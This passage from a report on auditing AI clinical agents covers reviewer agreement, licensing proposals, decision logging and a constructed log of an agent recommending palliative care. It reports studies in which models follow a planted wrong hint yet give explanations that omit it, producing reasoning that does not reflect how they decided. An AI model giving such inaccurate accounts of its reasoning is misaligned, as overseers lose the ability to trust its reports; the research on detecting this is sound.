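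| Morbidity and mortality conference | A death or serious complication | The treating team's presentation of the case | Colleagues' views on what should have happened | Lessons for staff, changes to procedures |
| Supervised practice | A clinician is in training or new to a procedure | Cases that a supervisor watches or checks | The competence needed to work alone | More independence or a longer period of supervision |
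| Continuing performance review | A regular date | Patients' outcomes, knowledge tests, records of further education | The requirements of the hospital and the specialty board | Renewal, retraining or suspended privileges |
| Ethics consultation | A request from clinicians, the patient or relatives | The record and conversations with the people involved | Ethical principles, law, hospital policy and the patient's values | Advice |

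According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a doctor earns a degree, passes national examinations and works under supervision before practicing alone. The hospital then grants the doctor privileges to perform specific procedures, reviews the outcomes and can suspend the privileges if it has safety concerns. State medical boards investigate complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke a license.

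*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how a university hospital in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, reviews patient deaths. Experienced nurses read the record of every patient who dies in the hospital and look for triggers, which are clues that care may have caused harm. If they find one, a doctor from the relevant specialty studies the record and presents it at a weekly meeting of at least four members of the hospital's review committee. The committee reaches a first conclusion, consults the physicians who treated the patient, and then decides whether an adverse event (harm caused by care) occurred, whether staff could have prevented it, and whether it contributed to the death.

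The physicians involved receive feedback, which they do not always welcome. According to Klein and colleagues, physicians commonly dispute the committee's judgement instead of examining the case. This is one reason the committee's reliability matters.

Reviewers in such settings usually rely on their own expert judgement of the care, because they have no list of correct actions to compare with the record. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* calls this method implicit review. Explicit rules would be more consistent, but patients, illnesses and treatments combine in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for most cases.

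### How often reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* notes that researchers often regard reliability of 0.7 or more as good, and that peer review often falls below that level.

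The Maastricht committee tested itself by re-reviewing 50 of its cases without seeing its earlier conclusions. It agreed with its earlier answer on whether an adverse event had occurred in 41 of the 50 cases, or 82 percent. Chance alone would have produced agreement in half of the 50, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Kappa was only 0.32 for whether staff could have prevented the harm. It fell to 0.03 when a different specialist examined the record the second time, although that figure is based on very few cases. Klein and colleagues suspect that the committee needed a clearer definition of "preventable".

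(They also report a kappa of 0.64 for preventability when the same specialist examined the record both times, alongside raw agreement of 57 percent. Kappa cannot be higher than raw agreement, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.)

*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) reported still lower agreement in a larger experiment. Thirty physicians from the United States and Canada read the same 319 summaries of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital, and rated how far medical care was responsible on a six-point scale. A rating of 4 or more counted as a judgement that an adverse event had occurred.

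The median kappa between pairs of the thirty physicians was 0.26. One physician found adverse events in 7 percent of the cases, while another found them in 68 percent. All thirty agreed in seven cases that care was not to blame, but they never all agreed that it was. Physicians' experience and attitudes to patient safety did not explain the differences.

Forster and colleagues then estimated how many reviewers a hospital would need to be confident in a finding. They had no independent record of which cases were true adverse events, so they inferred this from the pattern of ratings. They estimated that slightly less than half of the cases were, and that an average reviewer recognized 64 percent of these and correctly cleared 83 percent of the rest. On those figures, an adverse event is about 77 percent likely if one reviewer says "yes", 92 percent if two do, and 98 percent if three do. A hospital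 that wants to be 95 percent certain therefore needs three reviewers who all agree.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Discussing cases before recording their ratings would undermine that independence and could make the ratings seem more reliable than they are. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians discussed cases in pairs. Partners' judgements moved closer together, but agreement between different pairs rose only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.40.

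Reviewers' ratings are also more reliable for some types of care than for others. *Profiling quality of care* separates the variation in ratings into real differences between patients' records, differences between lenient and strict reviewers, and noise. Differences between records accounted for 46 percent of the variation for high blood pressure but only 16 percent for acute problems, where noise accounted for 64 percent.

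Reviewers agree much more closely on narrow questions. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* reports on a form for classifying non-technical errors, such as poor communication, in cases where surgical patients died. In a pilot with 430 deaths, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 for individual questions and was 0.69 overall. Agreement on facts is easier still, with a kappa of 0.97 when researchers extracted information for *Medical Marijuana Documentation Practices in Patient Electronic Health Records*. But a form cannot guarantee agreement on a broad judgement. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, reviewers who used a manual to assess reports on people's capacity to work reached a kappa of only 0.39 on the main overall question.

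Equal rigour is therefore a lower standard than it may sound. If one physician reviewed an AI agent's decisions, the share judged appropriate could depend more on the physician than on the agent. A committee could reduce this problem by having at least three members answer specific questions separately before they discuss a case. It could also borrow from the British review of hospital deaths described in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*. Those reviewers received a day's training, written guidance and a structured form, and discussed every possibly avoidable death with an expert.

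All these researchers studied judgements about the causes or quality of care, or about facts in a record. Reviewers could agree more or less often on whether an agent gave enough weight to a patient's wishes.

### Reviewing the pancreatic cancer case

Bisson and colleagues illustrate the ethical problem with a fictional 67-year-old patient who has metastatic pancreatic cancer, meaning that the cancer has spread. Two earlier lines of treatment have failed. The patient clearly wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis, and an FDA-authorized AI agent is managing the case. (Such an agent is still hypothetical. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.)

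In one version, the agent concludes that a third line of treatment would barely extend the patient's life and would be highly toxic. The patient's performance status, a measure of how well someone manages everyday activities, is also declining. The agent recommends palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms. Bisson and colleagues see this as putting avoiding risk above the patient's autonomy.

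In the other version, the agent gives the treatment as requested. The patient suffers severe side effects, declines rapidly and dies. The agent has respected the patient's autonomy, but Bisson and colleagues judge that it has failed on beneficence and nonmaleficence.

They do not take the case through a committee. A decision review could ask the same seven questions about each version:

| Question | The agent recommends palliative care | The agent gives the treatment |
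|---|---|---|
| What were the facts? | Who assessed the patient's performance status, and when? How much longer might treatment have extended life? | The same, and did recent tests show that the patient could tolerate the dose? |
| What did the patient want? | What did the patient hope to gain from more treatment? | Did the patient understand how small the benefit was and how severe the side effects could be? |
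| What were the options? | Did the agent consider a lower dose, a clinical trial, or a short course with an agreed stopping point? | Did it consider these, or palliative care alongside treatment? |
| Which principle came first? | Nonmaleficence | Autonomy |
| What was the justification? | The likely harm outweighed a very small benefit | An informed patient may accept a high risk for a small chance |
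| Who could have intervened? | The patient, a relative or an oncologist, while treatment was still possible | A clinician, before the first dose |
| What is the remedy? | A prompt conversation with an oncologist and a second opinion | An explanation to the family, a halt to the agent's chemotherapy orders, and a search for similar patients |

The reviewers would start with the agent's log entry for the case. They would also need the chart and, if possible, an account from the patient or family. The published case leaves most of the factual questions open. For example, if the agent relied on a model to predict survival, the committee would need to know whether the model's developers had trained it on data from similar patients.

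The two versions differ in the agent's role as well as in their ethical priorities. In the first, the agent only makes a recommendation, which the patient can reject. In medical ethics, patients have a strong right to refuse treatment, but a much weaker claim to receive treatment that a clinician expects to do more harm than good. An oncologist who recommended palliative care here would not normally violate the patient's autonomy. The agent's recommendation is more troubling if the patient has no oncologist to turn to, because it then amounts to a refusal to treat.

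In the second version, the agent takes an action that nobody can undo. Bisson and colleagues propose that a human should intervene when a decision crosses a predefined threshold, such as high risk or an irreversible outcome, and that the system should record who that person is. Third-line chemotherapy for a frail patient would clearly cross such a threshold. A recommendation against treatment might not, even though a few weeks' delay could leave the patient too ill to be treated. A hospital's override rules should therefore cover decisions to withhold treatment.

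The committee should also judge the second decision on what the agent could have known at the time, even though the patient's death makes that decision look worse. One way to guard against hindsight is to give some reviewers the record only up to the moment of decision.

On the facts given, the recommendation of palliative care seems defensible if the agent explained it and offered a way to challenge it. The treatment is harder to defend because no clinician confirmed that the patient understood the risks or was fit for the drug. Other reviewers might reasonably disagree.

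Today, a human doctor's decisions in the two versions would probably not receive equal attention. A death after toxic treatment could well go to a morbidity and mortality conference. A recommendation of palliative care would attract attention only if the patient or family objected. If committees used the same triggers for AI agents, they would see harm from treatment much more often than harm from withholding it.

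### Ethics consultations about AI

Clinical ethicists have begun to consider how their consultations should change. Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and two colleagues looked for consultations involving AI so that they could analyze the issues raised. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that they found no documented cases. Collins said his own institutions had not encountered any either, despite having a fair number of AI systems in place. He and his colleagues therefore wrote three hypothetical cases.

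The first resembles the pancreatic cancer case. A patient with advanced cancer wants to live for a specific length of time, and the oncologist asks an AI tool for the best way to achieve this. The tool recommends an unusual chemotherapy regimen without showing what information it used. The ethical question is whether the oncologist should offer the patient an option that nobody can explain. An ethicist might first ask whether any evidence besides the tool's recommendation supports the regimen. If the oncologist can find such evidence, the tool has only suggested an idea, and the oncologist can explain the regimen in the usual way. If not, offering it would mean asking the patient to trust the tool.

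In the second case, an AI tool rates a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends a psychiatric hold, but the primary care physician disagrees. Hospital policy makes the physician responsible for the decision, and the physician worries about being sued if they decide against a hold and the tool turns out to be right. That fear could lead to the patient losing their liberty for reasons that have little to do with their condition. The ethicist would therefore need to separate the clinical question from the legal one.

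In the third case, two physicians disagree about a diagnosis, and an AI system's output matches one physician's diagnosis. Collins asks whether the output should break the tie or count as one more piece of data. The answer depends partly on whether that physician saw the output before making the diagnosis. If so, the match is weaker evidence than if the physician had reached the diagnosis independently.

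Collins and his colleagues suggest that ethicists learn how to judge the quality of training data, how the FDA evaluates AI systems, how their own hospital chooses them, and what they can and cannot do. They do not expect ethicists to become technical experts. This training would help with all three cases, but in each a clinician notices a problem and can ask for advice. For an agent working alone, hospitals would need another way to bring in an ethicist, such as a rule that the agent must refer certain conflicts to one.

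### Where the comparison with a clinician breaks down

An AI system cannot feel shame, lose income or bear moral responsibility, so only the people and companies behind it can be held to account. A hospital can still protect future patients by withdrawing the system, as it would by suspending a doctor. In the Journal of Hospital Ethics (2026), editor Evan DeRenzo argues that the senior physician must remain responsible when AI is involved. Surgeon Niall Jones and bioethicist Katrina Bramstedt write in the same issue that "Responsible AI" is a misnomer, since the surgeon bears the ultimate responsibility. Holding the doctor responsible works in an operating room, where a surgeon is present, but is less convincing when an agent treats patients without supervision, because a doctor who never saw the case had no chance to prevent the error. A committee would instead have to review the hospital's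 decision to deploy the agent and the developer's design.

In other respects, AI is easier to examine than a doctor. A reviewer can rerun a case with one fact changed, as with the Decision2Care prototype. In the pancreatic cancer case, the reviewer could remove the patient's request for aggressive treatment and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the request may have had no influence, even if the log lists it as a reason. The reviewer could also change the patient's age or insurance status to check for unfair treatment.

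Repeating the case once is not enough because, as Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) points out, the outputs of generative AI can vary. Suppose an agent recommends chemotherapy in 30 of 100 runs with the patient's request included and in 25 of 100 runs without it. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The test must also use the same version of the agent and all the information it originally had. A large difference would show that the request affected the recommendation, but the committee would still have to judge whether it mattered enough.

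A fault in an AI agent can affect similar patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients. Reviewing one AI decision may therefore be more valuable than reviewing one human decision. A confirmed error should lead to a search for others, and hospitals need a way to warn each other.

A review's findings about an AI system may not stay valid for long. Many medical products use a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) that another company supplies and may update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. A doctor's abilities also change, but rarely so suddenly. A committee should record the exact version that made each decision it reviews. It could then save the reviewed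 cases and rerun them after every update to check that old faults have not returned.

### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Some researchers want much more of the system for overseeing clinicians to apply to AI. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue that device clearance suits generative AI poorly because the same model can do many different jobs. They propose a license instead.

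Under the licensing scheme Penn LDI describes, an AI system would first pass technical tests of defined skills, equivalent to a doctor's board examinations. It would then go through a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system. The license would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A hospital's AI governance committee would decide which functions to allow locally and could withdraw permission if the system performed badly. The system would take updated tests every year. Licensing boards could place it on probation, require changes or revoke its license, and would keep a public database of disciplined models.

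Licensing would give an AI system something like the privileges a hospital can restrict, which would fill one of the gaps in the peer review analogy. It would also make supervising clinicians and institutions liable when a system had a restricted license or performed higher-risk functions, while developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy in lower-risk functions.

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific proposal in *JAMA*. They define autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide on care "without per-case clinician review" (quoted in Hodges 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Bergman told Penn LDI that an agent would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. Clinicians would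 then review its cases during supervised deployment. The license would last one or two years and cover defined tasks in a particular setting. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the system, funded by developers' fees.

An examination can show that an agent knows medicine, but examiners may learn less from it about an AI system than about a person, because they can take for granted that a human candidate has also spent years with patients and usually has common sense. The supervised period is a better test because it could reveal how an agent handles a patient who rejects its advice. But it depends on clinicians' reviews of individual cases, so the disagreement that Forster and colleagues measured could affect which agents get a license. Bergman's proposal would be stronger with a rule on how many reviewers must see each case and what happens when they disagree.

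Model bills for state legislatures follow a similar idea with different priorities. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider and create a regulatory sandbox with "expedited ethical review". Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would distinguish informational from autonomous roles and preventive from critical conditions. It would also forbid states from using regulation to protect human clinicians' economic interests. Bergman would prefer that states leave certifying competence to the federal government. Bressman worries about a patchwork of state rules and wants states that experiment, as Utah has with prescribing, to set clear standards themselves rather than leave them to developers.

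In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests assessing the competency of generative AI devices in a way loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Developers would test a device on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical use. The scrutiny required could depend on how autonomously the device acts and how serious an error would be. Covington notes that the paper is not even draft guidance, proposes no separate framework for agents, and does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA is accepting comments until October 19, and formal guidance could be years away.

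### The argument against compulsory physician oversight

A licensed agent could still be required to work under a physician. Emanuel and a different group of co-authors argued against relying on such supervision in *JAMA* on August 17, 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* claims that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, suggesting diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI alone to do better at such tasks than physicians who use AI. They explicitly disagree with Wachter, Emanuel's co-author in April, who thinks AI-aided physicians will offer the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

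Medical Economics summarizes their main evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that adding AI improved results when humans were better at the task, but adding a human worsened the AI's results when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

Suppose, for example, that a physician catches half of an AI system's errors but wrongly overrules 1 percent of its correct decisions. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, the physician removes 50 and adds 9, so oversight helps. If the system makes only one error in 1,000 decisions, the physician removes half an error on average and adds about 10. With these invented figures, oversight stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 2 percent. The real threshold would depend on the physician, the task and how serious each kind of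 error is.

Critics mostly question whether AI has reached that point in real care. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the article relies on simulated cases, so its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel acknowledged that researchers had done few studies in real clinical settings, and blamed this partly on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Southwick also notes that Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who co-wrote the article, have commercial interests in the outcome. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

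In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises a different objection, that performing a medical task better does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. This result is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health. But the trial did not directly test AI working alone, because clinicians used the system as an aid.

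The American Medical Association rejects the idea more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", because medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. Oncologist Vinay Prasad is more sympathetic to the *JAMA* paper. He accepts that patients need human contact, but asks how much of it must come from a board-certified oncologist rather than, say, a nurse.

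Some people who do not favor autonomous AI also doubt physician oversight. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's result could lead to needless and harmful care, but to reject it the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient and take the blame if the tool was right.

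The *JAMA* argument does not apply directly to a committee that examines decisions afterwards, because the committee cannot turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The argument is also weaker when the best choice depends on the patient's values. Researchers can count diagnostic errors because they can usually establish the right diagnosis. They have no comparable right answer for the patient with pancreatic cancer, so they cannot show in the same way that an agent alone would decide better. A hospital could let an agent diagnose without supervision and still require a human to talk to that patient before anyone starts or rules out treatment.

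## What a log of ethical trade-offs records and how far it can be trusted

A committee reviewing an AI agent's decision depends on whatever the software stored at the time, whereas a doctor can explain a decision in person. The design of the log therefore limits what a later review can find.

### The Ethical Reasoning Module

Bisson and colleagues want every medical agent to consult an Ethical Reasoning Module. The module examines the ethics of the agent's decision and exchanges messages with the agent to reduce "ethical tension". It stores the inputs, the outputs, the reasoning traces (text a model generates while working towards an answer) and the intermediate messages. A hospital could use a module built into the agent, run one as separate software or buy the service from another company. Regulators would have to approve the module.

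The proposal does not specify what happens if the module and the agent still disagree after several messages, or how independent of each other they should be. If both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the decision was sound. A module from another company might be more independent, but the hospital would have to share patients' information with that company.

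Trying to reduce tension can also make the record less complete. The conflict in the pancreatic cancer case is real, and a committee would want to see it. If two programs exchange messages until they agree, the final justification could omit it. The module should therefore keep the agent's first decision and every objection unchanged, even if the agent later revises its plan.

A full record of a decision has three layers. The technical layer records which version of the model ran, when, and with what data. The clinical layer records the options, the choice, anyone who approved it and what happened to the patient. It should also show whether the agent only recommended an action or carried it out, a distinction that Dinc and Ardic call critical in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*. The ethical layer records which values conflicted, what the patient wanted and why one consideration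 outweighed another.

### What MedLog records

The most detailed logging design comes from Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*. Their protocol, MedLog, borrows the idea of syslog, a standard that lets different computer systems record events in a common format. MedLog creates a record each time a person or a program calls an AI model. The record has nine fields:

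| Field | Contents | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number, links to other steps of the same task | Technical event |
| Model | Model and version, with references to its documentation | Technical event |
| User | The person or program that called the model | Technical event |
| Target | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output | Technical event |
| Inputs | Data and instructions that the model received | Technical event, clinical decision |
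| Internal artifacts (optional) | Reasoning traces, retrieved documents, messages between agents, estimates of uncertainty | Technical event, possibly ethical justification |
| Outputs | What the patient or clinician sees, including any explanation | Clinical decision, possibly ethical justification |
| Outcomes | Later treatment and results, when available | Clinical decision |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Clinical decision |

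The software sends the first message when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then fails. The software can add outcomes and feedback weeks later.

MedLog records the technical event thoroughly and much of the clinical decision, but it has no field for the ethical justification. The ethics module's messages would fit best in the internal artifacts field, which is optional and meant for engineers and technical researchers. A hospital that wanted to review ethical decisions would have to make the internal artifacts field compulsory for its agents, and probably add separate fields for the patient's wishes and the competing considerations.

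Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places. It produced 223,840 records from 212 intensive care patients in Bern, 3,406 from 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, 3,766 from automated sepsis reporting for 60 patients in San Diego, and about 2.9 million from a New York system that predicts missed appointments. None of these systems was an agent choosing treatments, and the developers acknowledge that they still need to demonstrate logging of agents.

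The model in Bern warns of organ failure, and the records there revealed a fault that nobody could have seen in a single case. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 when the last blood test was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors were not worried. A clinician could easily have thought the falling score meant the patient was improving.

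The tetanus log created a record only when the model rated the risk above 50 percent, so it omits deteriorations that the model missed. An agent's log would have a similar gap if it recorded treatments but not decisions to withhold them.

### One decision, logged in full and in summary

The following log is an invented example for the version of the pancreatic cancer case in which the agent recommends palliative care. Every detail beyond the published case is fictional.

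*Constructed example: outline of the full transcript*

1. 09:14:02. The patient's request for more chemotherapy arrives and starts the agent, version 4.2.
2. 09:14:05. The agent retrieves the chart, including scans, blood tests and reports on two failed treatments.
3. 09:14:11. It finds a performance status of 3 on a scale from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead). A nurse recorded the score 16 days ago, when the patient had a chest infection. The previous score was 2.
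4. 09:14:13. It retrieves the patient's preference profile, which asks for aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. A social worker's note adds that the patient hopes to attend a daughter's wedding in seven weeks.
5. 09:14:20. It lists four options: full-dose chemotherapy, a reduced dose with a review after one cycle, a clinical trial, and palliative care alone.
6. 09:14:26. It drafts a recommendation for the reduced dose.
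7. 09:14:31. The ethics module objects that even a reduced dose could cause severe harm at a performance status of 3.
8. 09:14:38. The agent cites the patient's request. The module asks for evidence that the patient understands how small the benefit would be, and the agent finds no record of such a conversation.
9. 09:14:45. The agent changes its recommendation to palliative care. The module marks the conflict as resolved.
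10. 09:14:47. The software checks the rules for human review. They cover high-risk treatments only, so it sends the recommendation directly to the patient.

*Constructed example: ten-field summary of the same decision*

| Field | Summary | What the summary loses |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14, completed in 45 seconds | The order of events |
| Software | Agent version 4.2 with ethics module | Which program raised which point |
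| Trigger | Patient's request | The patient's own words |
| Clinical facts | Two failed treatments, performance status 3 | The score was 16 days old and dated from an infection |
| Patient's wishes | Aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis | The wedding in seven weeks |
| Options | Chemotherapy or palliative care | The reduced dose and the clinical trial |
| Decision | Recommended palliative care | The agent first favored a reduced dose |
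| Values in conflict | Autonomy and nonmaleficence | Nobody had checked what the patient understood |
| Stated reason | Likely harm outweighs small benefit | The reason followed the module's objection |
| Human review | Not required | The rules ignored decisions to withhold treatment |

Every entry in the summary is true, and a committee that read nothing else would probably approve the decision, but the full transcript supports a different conclusion. The patient may have recovered from the infection and become fit enough for a reduced dose, and the wedding suggests a specific goal that an oncologist could have discussed with them.

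A better summary would give the date and source of each clinical fact, list every option and flag any change of recommendation. Software can copy most of this from the technical record. A model needs to write new text only for the values in conflict and the stated reason, and reviewers should trust these entries least. Each line should link to the relevant part of the transcript, since few committees will have time to read every transcript.

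### Do the stated reasons explain the decision?

Even a complete transcript may not reveal why an agent made its choice. A language model can produce a sensible explanation that had little influence on its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. An unfaithful explanation can accompany a correct answer, so checking the answer does not establish whether the explanation is faithful.

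*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The models had to list up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the evidence for one step at a time and asked the question again. On average, only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer.

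This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor could also lose one and still answer correctly. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT initially answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, so removing steps could correct a large share of the 8 and still spoil more answers than it corrected. The accuracy of all three models in fact fell slightly.

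Their experiment with hints is more worrying for anyone who relies on logs. They added to each question a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option in 74 percent of cases, Claude in 80 percent and Gemini in 85 percent. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. In a hospital, the misleading line might be an old diagnosis copied from one note to the next. An agent could follow it and then give entirely different reasons for its decision. A reviewer could notice this only if the log had kept the inputs.

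Afolabi and colleagues also describe two medical studies from 2025. In one, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy dropped substantially. This suggests the models had relied partly on familiar patterns. The other study used a benchmark called MedOmni-45° to test models with seven kinds of hint, and no model combined strong performance with safe and open handling of the hints.

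A larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), changed medical facts in its questions. It tested 14 models and collected about 364,000 outputs. One edit changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing acute mountain sickness. A small Llama model gave the same answer, and its reasoning still referred to acute mountain sickness. Across the 11 models whose reasoning was readable, 72.9 percent of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer. Corrupting the reasoning also left accuracy almost unchanged.

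The 72.9 percent figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so the models were usually right to keep it. A faithful explanation might also leave out an edit that made no difference, such as a new age for the patient. The 11 models were fairly small, and results for larger ones could differ. But the mountain sickness example is a clear failure, because the reasoning described a different question from the one asked.

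Running the model several times does not solve the problem, because consistent answers can still come with invented reasons. In San Diego, repeated answers to the same question about a patient agreed 95.4 percent of the time on average, though less often on questions that required interpretation, such as whether the patient had an infection. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that agreement can hide explanations constructed after the fact, and finds that correct clinical answers often have less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones.

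The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* concludes that reading an explanation can never show whether it is faithful, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Testing this requires changing the evidence or the reasoning and rerunning the case, which a committee could do for its most serious cases. For other cases, the committee should treat the logged justification as an untested claim. Ethical reasons may be more or less faithful than the clinical ones in these experiments, which mostly used exam questions with one correct answer.

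### Unsafe steps behind correct diagnoses

A record of every step is useful even if the reasons recorded in it are unreliable, because a good final result can hide dangerous decisions along the way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases to seven AI systems. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 to an American one, and 108 published teaching cases. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence doctors could have had by then, and had to choose tests, treatments and where the patient should go next. Not every system received every case, partly because data rules kept the American records away from commercial models.

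Another AI model rated each decision for potential harm. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 300 complete sequences, and senior physicians settled their larger disagreements. The published rates are based on these human ratings. Among sequences that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, at least one decision could have caused moderate or severe harm in 55.2 percent of the Chinese cases, 76.2 percent of the American cases and 39.6 percent of the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 percent of the Chinese cases, but 35.2 percent of those sequences included a potentially unsafe decision.

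Chen and colleagues did not put human decisions through the same review, so these figures do not show that the systems were more dangerous than doctors. No patient received the recommended care. The ratings are also uncertain. When ten annotators judged the same 50 errors, their agreement on potential harm was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.16). The AI judge rated 50 percent of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent under the human reference standard. A hospital that used an AI judge alone to search its logs would therefore get many false alarms.

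The most common failure in the Chinese cases, at 42 percent, was leaving out an urgent action. Omissions are difficult to log because software records what an agent does. To find a missing treatment, a reviewer must know what information the agent had at each stage and compare its plan with good practice. The log should therefore save the available evidence at regular points, including when the agent does nothing.

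In the same study, the researchers took 150 sequences up to their first error, gave the system feedback and let it continue. A simple rejection, which only told the system to reconsider, fixed 24.8 percent of the errors, while feedback that explained the problem and the right action fixed 73.6 percent. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision followed within two stages in 30.2 percent of cases with detailed feedback, compared with 19.7 percent after a simple rejection. One possible reason is that the systems kept following the correction after new evidence had made it out of date. A log that ended when the error was corrected would not include these later decisions.

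### Privacy, disclosure and tampering

An ethical log can contain more intimate details than a medical chart. Bisson and colleagues propose preference profiles that would draw on advance directives, surveys of values and optional questionnaires about ethical beliefs. The log in the constructed example also contains a family event that the patient may have mentioned to a social worker in confidence. Patients should know that a committee might read such details, and reviewers should normally see them without the patient's name.

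MedLog limits the risk by controlling access and by storing references to clinical documents instead of copies. This also saves space, but if someone corrects the nurse's note after the decision, a later reviewer who follows the reference could find a version that the agent never read. The log needs to identify the exact version of each document, and the hospital has to keep that version.

Using references also affects who can see the record. Noori and colleagues suggest that AI outputs which influence care could stay in the patient's chart, with MedLog holding only references to them. They say this would keep MedLog outside the legal medical record and the "designated record set", the records that US patients generally have a right to see. But they also want patients to be able to download their AI records. A hospital would have to decide whether to give patients access to the log, and a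 patient has a strong claim to see the reasons if an agent has refused them chemotherapy.

In a malpractice case, the patient's lawyers could ask for the log if it was relevant, even if the hospital stored it separately. Legal protections for committee work vary between US states, and they may not cover a log that software creates during ordinary care. This may tempt hospitals to record less, but a hospital with no log would find it harder to defend a good decision.

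A log is useful as evidence only if nobody can change it without being detected. In MedLog, software sends messages through a write-only connection, which lets it add information but not read or edit earlier entries. An administrator with direct access to the database could still edit them. A common safeguard is to store a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint. An outside organization should keep copies of the fingerprints, because an administrator could otherwise recalculate them all to hide a change.

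The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new start dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is meant for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which have included medical devices.

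The Act does not require an ethical justification for each decision, so a hospital could comply with a purely technical log. Six months may also be too short for ethics review, since a family might complain a year after a patient's death. MedLog lets hospitals keep summaries for longer than detailed records, but the constructed example shows how much information they could lose that way. Hospitals should at least keep the full record of any decision that led to a complaint, a serious injury or a death.

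### What a log can establish without reliable reasons

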